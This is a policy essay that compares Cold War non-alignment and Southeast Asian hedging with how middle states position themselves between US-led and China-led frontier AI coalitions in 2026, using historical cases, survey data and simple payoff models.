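# Hedging between rival blocs: what the record of non-aligned and swing states predicts for frontier AI governance

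## Middle states, then and now

A middle state is a sovereign state, of any size, placed between two or more competing great powers. During the Cold War, dozens of governments were in that position between the United States and the Soviet Union, and many of them took aid, arms and trade from both. Today the rivals are the United States and China, which compete over, among other things, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run them). Most other governments want access to both technologies, but few want to take on one rival's rules and quarrels along with them. How much they can learn from the Cold War depends on how similar the two situations are.

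### The blocs and the states outside them

The wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow broke down over the future of occupied Europe. In 1947 President Truman promised help to governments under communist pressure, and in 1949 twelve Western states founded NATO. The Soviet Union and seven allies responded with the Warsaw Pact in May 1955. By then Western governments had also set up two alliances in Asia, the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization and the Baghdad Pact. A government that joined could expect weapons and money. But many of the countries weighing that offer had been colonies ten years earlier, and they did not want to use their independence to join a conflict between other powers.

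In April 1955 India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Burma and Ceylon convened a conference of Asian and African states at Bandung in Indonesia. Bandung only partly deserves its reputation as the birth of non-alignment, because the participants included Communist China and three members of Western alliances, Pakistan, Turkey and the Philippines. The final communiqué glossed over this difference. It upheld each country's right to defend itself, alone or collectively, but urged states to abstain from defence arrangements that served the particular interests of a big power. No second Bandung conference took place. According to *Belgrade*, a pamphlet by Homer Jack, the only American with official observer status at the later Belgrade conference, several of the Bandung hosts hesitated to form a bloc and did not want to decide whether to invite the Soviet Union.

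The Non-Aligned Movement dates from that later conference, which opened in Belgrade on 1 September 1961. Its chief movers were President Nasser of Egypt and President Tito of Yugoslavia, a communist whom Stalin had expelled from the Soviet bloc in 1948. This time, states had to meet five criteria to be invited, which a preparatory meeting in Cairo had agreed and Jack reprints. A state had to follow an independent policy of coexistence and non-alignment, or at least show a trend that way, and it had to support movements for national independence. It could not belong to a multilateral military alliance "concluded in the context of great power conflicts". The last two criteria allowed bilateral pacts and foreign bases only if they had not been agreed in that context.

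That qualification left room for states with military ties to either bloc. Ethiopia, where the US Army ran a listening station, took part, as did Cuba, which by then had received arms from the Soviet bloc. Nigeria, Togo and Upper Volta publicly declined. In all, 25 governments participated, and Bolivia, Brazil and Ecuador sent observers.

Judging by the agenda, they wanted self-determination and an end to colonialism, general disarmament and a ban on nuclear tests, a discussion of foreign bases, a stronger United Nations, and some remedy for unequal economic development. They disagreed about priorities, with Nehru of India putting the danger of nuclear war first and Sukarno of Indonesia caring more about colonialism. The members also did not keep an equal distance from the two powers. Just as the delegates gathered, Moscow announced that it was resuming nuclear tests, and their response was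 so mild that Jack, a sympathetic witness, called it a "dismaying double standard". Non-alignment meant staying out of the blocs while remaining free to take positions, including ones that favored one side.

### Five labels that people confuse

*Neutral* is the oldest of the terms and the only one with a settled legal meaning. The European powers recognised Switzerland's permanent neutrality in 1815, and the Hague Conventions of 1907 require a neutral to give neither side in a war military help and to keep both armies off its territory. The law places few limits on a neutral's trade and sympathies, and Switzerland's were clearly with the West.

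*Non-aligned* refers to a declared policy of joining neither Cold War military bloc while staying active in world politics. India is the standard case. Nehru's government criticized both superpowers and accepted help from both, a more active policy than Swiss neutrality.

A state hedges, whatever its government calls the policy, when it avoids full commitment to either rival and takes offsetting measures toward both so that it has something to fall back on. Vietnam does this with unusual care. It rules out military alliances and foreign bases, and in 2023 it raised relations with the United States to its top diplomatic rank, which China had held since 2008.

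A *middle power* is a state with substantial but not great-power resources, whatever its alignment. South Korea, for example, is a middle power and a treaty ally of the United States, which stations troops there.

*Swing state* is the newest label, and it comes from American elections. Daniel Kliman and Richard Fontaine brought it into foreign policy in *Global Swing States* (2012), written for the German Marshall Fund and the Center for a New American Security. They applied it to Brazil, India, Indonesia and Turkey, four democracies with large, growing economies, a central place in their regions and unsettled views on the international order. They argued that because American resources were limited, Washington should focus on countries whose choices it could still influence.

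Later writers kept the name but loosened the criteria. In 2023, Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs wrote of "geopolitical swing states" that matter because they hold a critical piece of a supply chain or have capital to deploy. By 2025 Fontaine, now writing with Gibbs McKinley, had added Saudi Arabia and South Africa, so democracy was no longer a condition. Brazil has stayed on Fontaine's list throughout. The metaphor is slanted because it casts the middle state as a voter and the great powers as candidates. It also suggests that the middle state will eventually have to choose between them, a choice that hedging states aim to postpone.

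The labels can overlap. In 2026, India belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, hedges between rival blocs, and is both a middle power and a swing state.

### The rivalry in AI and the two sets of rules

American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the most capable models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek follow close behind and release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission for each use. According to South Korean government figures cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight.

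The gap in hardware is wider. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States accounts for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15 per cent. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them. China's main alternative comes from Huawei.

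The two governments regulate AI differently, though the contrast is less simple than "state against market". China has followed one national plan since 2017 and has added binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. A company offering the public a chatbot that could sway opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Since 2025 policy has focused more on spreading AI through the whole economy. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, adds that Chinese planners treat private firms as instruments of state aims and protection against AI's harms as secondary.

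President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety in 2025, and that July he published an Action Plan that treats AI as a race for the United States to win. Federal oversight of frontier developers is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. California and New York have passed AI laws despite federal opposition.

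The stricter American rules are export controls, which let the government forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or access to foreigners. CERRE argues that the Action Plan, by asserting state influence over everything from energy supply to standards, brings federal policy closer to the Chinese model. That seems fair as a description of industrial strategy, but companies launching products still face very different rules, because Beijing requires checks before launch while Washington mostly just requests them.

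The two governments also want different things from other countries. The Action Plan aims for worldwide adoption of the full American AI stack, from chips to models. Chinese policy favours open-source AI and governance under the United Nations. Each government now has a coalition that reflects its aims.

### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica is a US-led coalition on AI supply chains, run from the State Department. The United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. Australia's Department of Industry (2025) published the text as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*. It is short and creates no legal obligations. The signatories say they will reduce "excessive dependencies", coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, cooperate on screening investment,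 and help one another keep sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The text does not name China, but China seems to be the only country that fits.

In return, signatories "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full AI stack. This promise is soft, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about India's decision to join, noted that no licensing requirements were attached to it yet. The State Department also said in March 2026 that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from the records how much, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

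Pax Silica has nonetheless kept gaining members. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories by August, including the European Union. On 15 November, an inner group of ten signed a further declaration in San Francisco and planned five working groups. The ten included India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, none of which is a US treaty ally.

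WAICO, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, is China's counterpart to Pax Silica. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Pax Silica rests on a declaration, while WAICO is a treaty-based intergovernmental organisation with a decision-making council, a secretariat that carries out the council's decisions, and a permanent seat in Shanghai. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first member to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so the organisation is not yet fully operating.

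WAICO's offer is aimed at poorer countries. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by the European standards bodies' office in China, lists three priorities: building members' capacity through training and joint research, matching those who need AI with those who supply it, and supporting the UN's role. Any state may join, and members initially commit to little beyond the organisation's general principles. If membership has a drawback, it may come later, in the form of technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising these standards among WAICO's main functions. SESEC leaves open whether this will lead members to adopt Chinese-led standards.

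Pax Silica has no treaty, but its members include the makers of chips and frontier models, which are scarcer than what WAICO offers. WAICO has a treaty and can provide training, open models and a say in decisions. A government could reasonably want to sign up to both, as Kazakhstan has.

### Which middle states have AI capacity

No middle state has the whole AI stack, but several have a part that others need, or enough capacity of their own to be worth courting. The table leaves out Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate statement.

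| State | Models | Chips and equipment | Data centres | State testing institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Eight notable models in 2025 | High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Large state-backed purchases of Nvidia chips | AI Safety Institute |
| Japan | Noetra's models for robots, in development | Wafers, materials, production machinery | Planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors | AI Safety Institute |
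| France | Mistral | Little at the leading edge | Growing, partly through Mistral | INESIA |
| Netherlands | None near the frontier | ASML's lithography machines, which print chip patterns | Regional hub | Relies on the EU's AI Office |
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind's London laboratories, under US ownership | Arm's processor designs | Public research supercomputers | AI Security Institute |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon and K2, both open-weight | None | Abu Dhabi campus planned for 5 gigawatts | Little so far |
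| India | Sarvam's Indian-language models | Design workforce; first large plant under construction | Shared public pool of processors | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian languages | Older-generation chips and memory | Regional hub, short of land and power | AI Safety Institute |
| Malaysia | Little so far | Assembly and testing of chips | Rapid growth in Johor | Little so far |

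Most of these strengths depend on the strengths of other countries. Brookings points out that Japan's Noetra, a state-selected consortium, will train its models on Nvidia hardware, which leaves it exposed to American jurisdiction, and that Mistral relies on Nvidia chips and Microsoft's financing.

The states with the most to bargain with are, on the whole, already on the American side. Five of the nine states (South Korea, Japan, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) are treaty allies of the United States, and eight have signed Pax Silica, France through the EU. Only Malaysia has joined WAICO, and SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technology of their own.

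### What a comparison can predict

Past non-alignment is a poor guide to which AI grouping a country has joined. Of the 25 governments that took full part at Belgrade, seven have successors in WAICO with the same or nearly the same country name: Algeria, Cambodia, Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Myanmar and Sudan. India, which did as much as any country to invent non-alignment, signed Pax Silica.

The link between a set of conditions and a result can carry over from one period to another. When Washington withdrew its offer to help finance Egypt's Aswan dam in 1956, Moscow later paid for it. The Soviet Union had the money and the engineers and wanted Egypt's friendship, and the dam could wait a few years for a builder. Those conditions explain the result, not Egypt's non-alignment. Applying the case to a Gulf state that wants AI chips means asking separately whether China has good enough chips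 to spare, whether it would part with them, whether Washington would punish the purchase, and how much harm a two-year delay would do. If the conditions hold, a similar result is a reasonable bet, but if one of them fails, the old case may point to the opposite result. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's *Thinking in Time* (1986) gives officials much the same advice, to write down the similarities and differences before relying on an analogy. Because the cases are few and no two match exactly, this method yields only rough odds.

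## Why states hedge, and when it pays

Political scientists have studied when states hedge more closely than they have studied most other behavior of middle states. Their main evidence comes from Southeast Asia, where governments have dealt with a rising China and a distant United States since the Cold War ended. The most influential theorist is Cheng-Chwee Kuik of the National University of Malaysia.

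### Insurance against a bad bet

*Explaining Hedging* (Kuik, 2024) defines hedging as "insurance-seeking behaviour under high-stakes and high-uncertainty conditions". Similarly, a farmer who sells part of a crop in advance at a fixed price gives up some profit if prices rise in order to limit the loss if they fall. A hedging government builds ties with both rivals and accepts that neither will treat it as a close partner.

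Kuik (2020), writing with Gilbert Rozman, argues in *Light or Heavy Hedging* that a government that refuses to take sides is hedging only if it also takes offsetting measures toward both rivals; otherwise it is non-aligned. The theory covers regions where at least two great powers compete for influence and no institution can stop them from encroaching on weaker neighbours.

Kuik and Rozman divide states' opposing measures toward a rising power into six types. Most of the examples below come from Jürgen Haacke's *The Concept of Hedging and its Application to Southeast Asia* (2019) and Evelyn Goh's *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers* (The Asan Forum, 2016).

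| Measure | Purpose | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic pragmatism | Gain | Takes the rising power's trade and investment | Malaysia's port and railway projects with China |
| Binding engagement | Gain | Draws it into regular talks and regional bodies | Indonesia's annual defence dialogue with China |
| Limited bandwagoning | Gain | Defers to it on selected issues | Malaysian officials playing down incidents with China at James Shoal in 2013 and 2014 |
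| Economic diversification | Insurance | Spreads trade and investment across partners | Malaysia's decision to join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact then backed by Washington |
| Dominance denial | Insurance | Uses diplomacy to keep other powers involved | Singapore's public appeals to Washington to complete the same pact |
| Indirect balancing | Insurance | Builds up forces and defence ties without naming an enemy | Malaysia's exercises with the US Navy |

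All hedgers use both kinds of measure, but in different proportions. The states Kuik calls heavy hedgers put more into political and military insurance than light hedgers do.

Hardly any government admits to hedging. Kuik's *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement* gives two main reasons. The word sounds two-faced, and announcing the policy would tell a powerful neighbour that it is not trusted, which would raise the risk the government wants to reduce. Officials say "independent", "equidistant" or "multi-aligned" instead, so researchers have to infer hedging from behaviour.

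### Uncertainty abroad, legitimacy at home

According to Kuik, whether a government hedges depends on how sure it is that one power poses an immediate threat and that another will reliably protect it. A government that is sure of both balances against the threatening power. If it faces a clear threat but has no dependable protector, it gives in to the threatening power for safety. If it has a dependable patron and faces no serious threat, it sides with the patron for profit. A government that is sure of neither will hedge, and Kuik thinks this is by far the most common situation.

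He attributes the way a state hedges to its domestic politics. Small states want security, prosperity and autonomy, but no single policy provides all three. An alliance, for example, increases security but reduces autonomy. When no threat is pressing, rulers rank these goals according to what keeps them in power. A government that depends on economic growth for its authority will accept a great power's investment and play down the long-term danger to sovereignty, while one that depends on nationalism will be more willing to defy that power.

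The best evidence that governments hedge to strengthen their legitimacy at home is that exposure to China does not predict how heavily a country hedges. Malaysia hedges lightly despite a territorial dispute with China, while Singapore hedges heavily without one. Kuik's explanation is that Malaysia's ruling coalition needed Chinese trade and did not want to alienate Muslim voters by looking too close to Washington. Singapore's ruling party built its authority on keeping a tiny trading state safe and open, and saw the American presence as part of that. But every government has domestic reasons for what it does, so a scholar can find a legitimacy motive for almost any policy after the event. A fair test would identify the motive before the policy changed.

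### Who counts as a hedger

Haacke compared leading scholars' conclusions about the same countries and found that they disagreed more in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Part of the reason is that they used "hedging" to mean different things.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper, in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015), define a hedger as a state whose signals leave both great powers unsure how far it shares their security interests. They exclude behavior that involves no trade-off, so trading with China while training with the American navy counts only if it forces a choice about security. Treaty allies of the United States and countries with serious territorial conflicts with China rarely qualify, because those alliances and conflicts push them toward balancing. Goh likewise excludes treaty allies. Ian Chen and Alan Yang, whose 2013 study Haacke reviews, instead classify states by how they perceive China. In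 their account, a state hedges if it fears China but expects to profit from it, or if it does not fear China but expects little profit.

| Country | Kuik | Goh | Lim and Cooper | Chen and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Light hedger | Hedger | Emerging US partner | Hedger |
| Singapore | Heavy hedger | Hedger | Hedger | Hedger |
| Indonesia | Heavy hedger | Hedger | Hedger | Not a hedger |
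| Vietnam | Heavy hedger | Constrained by China, moving toward hedging | Emerging US partner | Not a hedger |
| Philippines | Moving toward light hedging around 2017 | US ally | Resolute US ally | Not a hedger |
| Thailand | Hedger, despite its US alliance | US ally | Reserved US ally | Hedger |

Singapore is the only country that all four agree is hedging, and Haacke thinks they are wrong. He separates a risk, which may turn into harm, from a threat, which is already doing damage. States hedge against risks and balance against threats. He tells the two strategies apart by how leaders talk, what weapons and exercises they pay for, and how ambiguous they are about whom they would side with in a crisis. Malaysia meets his test for hedging, but he concludes that Singapore is balancing. In 2016, Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong told Singaporeans that their country depended on two sea lanes and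 warned, "You block one, you die." Singapore has bought submarines able to tail Chinese ones, and it hosts American patrol aircraft that can hunt them. Its military ties with China are thin by comparison.

Haacke and Ciorciari (2022), in *Hedging as Risk Management*, add that if any mix of engagement and precaution counts as hedging, nearly every state hedges and the term is no longer useful. They would exclude the pursuit of gain from the definition. Other scholars they cite go further, suggesting that hedging is little more than prudent diplomacy, or a by-product of disagreement among ministries.

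The critics have the stronger argument about prediction, because a policy that requires no sacrifice is a poor guide to what a government will do when it has to make one. Kuik's wider definition is still useful for describing policy, because it covers trade and technology as well as defence.

### What hedging has to pay

Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on each side's odds of winning. Suppose that two powers, A and B, compete and one of them will win. To use invented numbers, a state gets 10 if it sided with the winner, 0 if it sided with the loser, and 6 if it hedged, whoever wins.

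Let *p* be the chance that A wins. On average, siding with A is worth 10*p*, siding with B is worth 10(1 − *p*), and hedging is worth 6. Hedging therefore beats siding with A when *p* is below 0.6 and beats siding with B when *p* is above 0.4, so it is the best policy only while each side's chance of winning is between 40 and 60 per cent. Even at 50 per cent the advantage is small, 6 against 5.

The width of that band depends on the assumed payoffs. If hedging is worth 7, the band runs from 30 to 70 per cent. If it is worth 5, hedging only ties with picking a side, and only at even odds, so a great power that could lower the value of hedging from 6 to 5 would remove the reason to hedge. Higher stakes widen the band. If backing the loser leaves a state with −10 instead of 0, siding with A is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*). This stays below 6 until *p* reaches 0.8, so hedging is best between 20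 and 80 per cent. This agrees with Kuik's claim that governments hedge more when either the stakes or the uncertainty rise.

The calculations so far assume that the choice is final. If, under the original payoffs, a state that backed the loser can change sides afterwards, it collects 10 minus a switching cost *c*, and siding with A is worth 10 − *c*(1 − *p*). At even odds, hedging is better only if *c* is above 8. If *c* is 5, backing the favourite is better than hedging whatever the odds, because the expected loss from switching is never more than 2.5. The case for hedging therefore depends on commitments being hard to reverse.

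### Four Southeast Asian records

For 14 years after independence in 1957, Malaysia relied on a defence agreement with Britain, which protected it from communist insurgents and from the low-intensity war that Indonesia launched in 1963. In 1968 Britain decided to withdraw its forces from east of Suez, and in 1969 President Nixon told Asian allies to expect less American help. Malaysia joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1970, and the arrangement that replaced the British alliance in 1971 obliged its members only to consult one another. Kuik's theory fits this sequence well on doubts about the patron, which came just before the change of policy. It fits less well on threat, because communist guerrillas kept fighting in Malaysia until 1989.

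Non-alignment gradually became hedging as Malaysia added ties to both powers. It trains often with American forces, in more than 75 activities a year by one count Haacke cites. It held its first joint naval exercise with China in 2015 and ordered four Chinese patrol ships the following year. Kuik admits that the two relationships are unequal, with closer defence ties to Washington and broader economic and diplomatic ties to Beijing. Malaysia also plays down its ties with Washington. Goh notes that it publicly denied letting US patrol planes fly from its territory, although American sources said the flights took place.

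Singapore's version is more open. It has hosted an American naval logistics command since 1992 and built a base that can berth aircraft carriers, but China is its largest trading partner. In 2016 the Hong Kong authorities detained nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan. Singapore continued the exercises, and two years later it signed an improved trade agreement with Beijing. Whether this counts as heavy hedging or balancing, Singapore has kept its trade with China despite its security ties with the United States.

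Indonesia, which has a tradition of "free and active" foreign policy, keeps more distance from both Washington and Beijing. Washington cut military ties after Indonesian troops massacred civilians in East Timor in 1991, and partly restored them only in 2005, the year Jakarta signed a strategic partnership with Beijing. Indonesia held naval exercises with China in 2013 and 2014, sank foreign fishing boats in its waters in 2015, many of them Chinese, and turned down joint drills with China in 2016. Its military spending rose 122 per cent between 2005 and 2014, though from a low base.

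The Philippines has swung much further. It has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, but the large American bases closed in 1992. In 2004 it agreed with Beijing on a joint survey for oil and gas around disputed islands. China took control of Scarborough Shoal after a two-month stand-off in 2012. Manila then turned back to Washington, took China to arbitration and, in 2014, gave American forces access to its bases. President Duterte, elected in 2016, courted Beijing for investment. By 2025 Kuik was describing the country as balancing against China again. The treaty and the Chinese ships were there both before and after Duterte's election. This fits poorly with the theory that domestic politics determines how a state hedges, because here it seems to have determined whether the state hedged at all.

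Researchers have spent more effort on who hedges than on what hedgers gained. In the South China Sea, hedgers and American allies seem to have fared similarly. China seized Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines, an American treaty ally, in 2012, and in 2015 Malaysia, a hedger, protested about a Chinese coast guard ship 84 nautical miles off its coast. Hedgers seem to have done better in trade and investment, but nobody knows what Singapore or Malaysia would have received from China as declared American allies.

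### If they had to choose

The ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys Southeast Asia's elite each year. For *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), it questioned 2,008 people online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. They came from all eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and worked in business, government, research, civil society and the media, or international organisations. Asked which power ASEAN should align with if forced to choose, 52.0 per cent chose China and 48.0 per cent the United States. A year earlier, the United States had led by 52.3 to 47.7.

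| Share choosing China (per cent) | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN average | 47.7 | 52.0 |
| Indonesia | 72.2 | 80.1 |
| Malaysia | 70.8 | 68.0 |
| Singapore | 47.1 | 66.3 |
| Vietnam | 26.5 | 40.8 |
| Philippines | 13.6 | 23.2 |

The change in the average is too small to support a strong conclusion. The researchers chose respondents for their knowledge and position instead of drawing a random sample, and they gave every country equal weight, so about 66 people from Timor-Leste counted as much as 246 from Singapore. Timor-Leste was included in the average for the first time this year, and without it China's share would have been 51.4 per cent. The 19-point jump in Singapore is harder to attribute to the survey's method, though different people answer each year.

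Only 6.3 per cent of respondents said that ASEAN must pick a side, while 55.2 per cent wanted it to strengthen its unity and 24.1 per cent wanted it to keep refusing to choose. Picking China did not mean trusting it, since 39.8 per cent expressed trust in China, compared with 44.0 per cent in the United States. Judging by these answers, much of the region is in the position where Kuik's theory expects states to hedge. Just over half named American leadership under President Trump among their government's top three geopolitical worries, and almost as many named aggressive behaviour in the South China Sea. Joanne Lin, the survey's lead author, wrote in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* (2026) that not taking sides remains the preference but is becoming harder to sustain.

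Kurlantzick (2026), in *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China*, notes that the survey predates the American war with Iran, which left much of Asia short of fuel and angry with Washington. China banned petroleum exports during the crisis and gave its neighbours little help, so neither Washington nor Beijing was a dependable patron.

### The odds and the switching costs in AI

To apply the payoff example to AI, a government has to decide what winning means. If it means building the most capable models, the American lead in computing power makes the United States look like the strong favourite. A government that gave it an 80 per cent chance would be outside the 40 to 60 band and should side with Washington. If winning means supplying the AI that most of the world uses, the contest is much closer, because Chinese open-weight models are cheap and not far behind. It is also possible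 that neither side wins and two strong suppliers carry on for decades. Siding with the weaker one would then have a payoff well above 0, which narrows the band for hedging.

Hedging can make sense even when the race looks settled, if a state doubts that its patron will keep supplying it. Let *q* be the chance that Washington keeps supplying a friendly state on the agreed terms, and suppose that a state it cuts off gets nothing. Siding with the United States is then worth 10*pq*. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.7, that is 5.6, less than the hedger's 6. At that value of *p*, alignment is the better choice only if the government thinks supply is more than 75 per cent likely to continue. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) adds that continued access may carry conditions, such as limits on cooperation with Chinese technology, security commitments or matching procurement rules, and that the United Arab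 Emirates has accepted such terms. These conditions make alignment less valuable and harder to leave.

Early lock-in probably does less harm with models than with hardware. Most states reach frontier AI through programming interfaces and cloud services. An office that has built software on one company's model can switch to another after some rewriting and testing, so it has little reason to use a worse model now to avoid dependence later. A national data centre is a bigger commitment because its chips, trained staff and software all suit one supplier, and it often comes with a licence that sets conditions. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, and the government can choose again when it replaces them.

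*Sovereign AI* (2025) proposes that a state open itself to foreign technology until the extra benefit of collaboration equals the extra cost of dependence. That is sound economics, but nobody seems to have good figures for the cost of dependence, and the paper itself suggests starting to track such returns every quarter.

Hedging in AI may also bring smaller benefits than it did in trade and defence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) summarises the AI policy writer Anton Leicht's argument that the urge toward AI sovereignty is a misjudged reflex that leaves states on a "permanent periphery". On his view, the hedger's payoff in the example is well below 6. Whether he is right depends mostly on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and cheap or open ones. If the premium is small, a state can hedge with open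 models and lose little. If it is large, a hedger that ends up without the best systems loses heavily, above all in cyber security. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that attackers will have near-frontier tools whatever the defender is allowed to buy.

AI also differs from the Southeast Asian cases because it is both a commercial and a military technology. Malaysia could trade with China and train its forces with the United States because trade and defence were largely separate. With AI, a chip supplier may object to a rival's equipment in the same building. A state can still take opposite measures at different layers, for instance by running Chinese open-weight models on American chips. It can also keep copies of open models as an inexpensive fallback without asking anyone's permission, though the copies will become outdated.

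Little of what middle states did in 2026 would count as hedging by Lim and Cooper's test. Kazakhstan, for example, has so far given up almost nothing by joining both Pax Silica and WAICO. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats Singapore as a "technological swing state" that gains influence from delay and hedging, but Singapore signed Pax Silica at the start and has stayed out of WAICO, even though two-thirds of its respondents in the ISEAS survey would pick China if forced to choose. Indonesia and Malaysia, where the preference for China is as strong or stronger, joined WAICO. A large purchase of chips from one side on terms that shut out the other would be a stronger signal because the buyer would give up more, and the Emirates' agreement with Washington comes closer to that than any of these memberships.

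## Pressure to join only one side

Kazakhstan's membership in both coalitions did it little harm because neither had yet barred its members from joining the other. A great power that dislikes this arrangement can end it by making membership exclusive, by penalizing dealings with its rival through the loss of aid, arms or licences, or by offering protection to a government too frightened to refuse.

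### What a penalty does to the payoffs

In the earlier payoff example, hedging was worth 6 and was the best policy while each power's chance of winning was between 40 and 60 per cent. If power A imposes a penalty of 1 on every hedger, hedging is worth 5. It then ties with picking a side at even odds and is worse than backing the likelier winner at any other odds. A smaller penalty *t* narrows the range in which hedging is best to 20(1 − *t*) percentage points.

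A's threat has less effect if governments doubt that A will carry it out. If they think there is a one-in-four chance that A will enforce the penalty, the expected penalty is 0.25, and hedging is still the best choice between 42.5 and 57.5 per cent.

The result also depends on which states A penalises. If A punishes every state that deals with B, including those that have sided with B outright, joining B becomes less attractive too, and hedging remains the best policy when A's chance is between 40 and 50 per cent. To eliminate that range, A has to penalise hedgers in particular, as a rule on exclusive membership does.

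Higher stakes make a hedger harder to pressure into joining one side. When backing the loser gives a payoff of −10 instead of 0, a penalty of 1 narrows the range in which it hedges only from 20–80 per cent to 25–75 per cent, and A would need a penalty of 6 to eliminate that range.

An offer of protection makes siding with A more valuable but doesn't change the value of hedging. Under the original payoffs, the protection has to be worth 2 to a state before the range closes. A country with no dangerous neighbours may value it at nothing, while one that expects an invasion may value it at far more than 2.

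### Dulles and the neutrals

On 9 June 1956 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, gave a speech at Iowa State College about America's alliances, which by then covered 42 countries. He said that neutrality was becoming obsolete and, except in very unusual circumstances, was "an immoral and shortsighted conception". Governments in Asia took this as a demand to choose a side.

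Eisenhower had taken a milder line three days earlier, telling reporters that the United States had stayed neutral for about 150 years. American spending was closer to Eisenhower's view. On 29 August Washington agreed to supply India with $360 million of surplus food, and in October Eisenhower told Congress that aid to communist Yugoslavia should continue. The main exception was Egypt, which lost American funding for the Aswan dam in July. In *The Specter of Neutralism* (1989), the historian H. W. Brands studied American dealings with all three countries and concluded that Truman and Eisenhower cared more about a neutral country's usefulness against Moscow than about its neutrality.

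Allies still received more than neutral states. Pakistan, which belonged to both Western alliances in Asia, got American tanks and jets that India did not. For most neutral governments, the consequence of staying out was missing such rewards, which they could accept as long as they felt safe.

### India's treaty with Moscow

India stopped feeling safe in 1971. That March the Pakistani army began a violent crackdown in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and by the end of the year about ten million refugees had crossed into India. War with Pakistan looked likely. In July President Nixon announced a visit to China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and was friendly with Pakistan. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had just returned from a secret trip to Beijing that Pakistan helped arrange. Kissinger warned India's ambassador not to count on American support if China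 intervened.

Moscow had been proposing a treaty since 1969, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had held back. India signed on 9 August 1971, less than four weeks after Nixon's announcement. The treaty stopped short of an alliance. If either country was attacked or threatened, the two would consult at once and take "appropriate effective measures". Each also promised not to join a military alliance aimed at the other, and the Soviet Union declared its respect for India's non-alignment.

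India got the protection it needed when war broke out in December. The Soviet Union vetoed three Security Council resolutions that would have stopped the Indian advance, and China stayed out. Washington suspended some of its aid to India and sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, but too late to change the outcome.

India never gave Moscow a base or joined the Soviet plan for collective security in Asia, but it came to rely on the Soviet Union for most of its imported weapons. In January 1980, India abstained when the UN General Assembly voted to deplore the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The threat from Pakistan had ended India's equal distance from the two powers within weeks, and its dependence on Soviet arms kept it from restoring that position long afterward.

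### The movement's tilt under Cuba

The Non-Aligned Movement faced pressure from one of its own members in 1979, when Cuba hosted its summit in Havana and became its chair. Fidel Castro, whose government depended on Soviet aid, wanted the movement to treat the Soviet bloc as its natural ally. Tito travelled to Havana to oppose this. The members kept the phrase "natural ally" out of the final declaration, though much of the text was harsher on Washington than on Moscow. Burma, one of the movement's founders, left in protest.

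In December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement. The General Assembly condemned the invasion by 104 votes to 18, with most non-aligned states in favour and Cuba against. Cuba had been seeking a seat on the Security Council and led Colombia in most of the 154 ballots, but never reached the necessary two-thirds. It withdrew in January 1980, and Mexico took the seat.

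Cuba failed partly because no great power belonged to the movement, so members could resist Cuba as chair without directly confronting its patron. WAICO's members have less of this protection because China is a member.

### Huawei and the 5G campaign

The closest recent parallel began in 2018, when the United States started urging other governments to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks. American officials argued that Beijing could use the equipment to spy or to shut networks down. Huawei denied this and was often the cheapest supplier.

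Washington's declared coalition grew quickly, and by the end of 2020 the State Department counted more than 50 countries in its Clean Network, a group pledged to avoid untrusted suppliers. Brazil endorsed the group's principles that November, but a year later it let operators use Huawei equipment in their commercial networks and excluded the company only from a separate government network.

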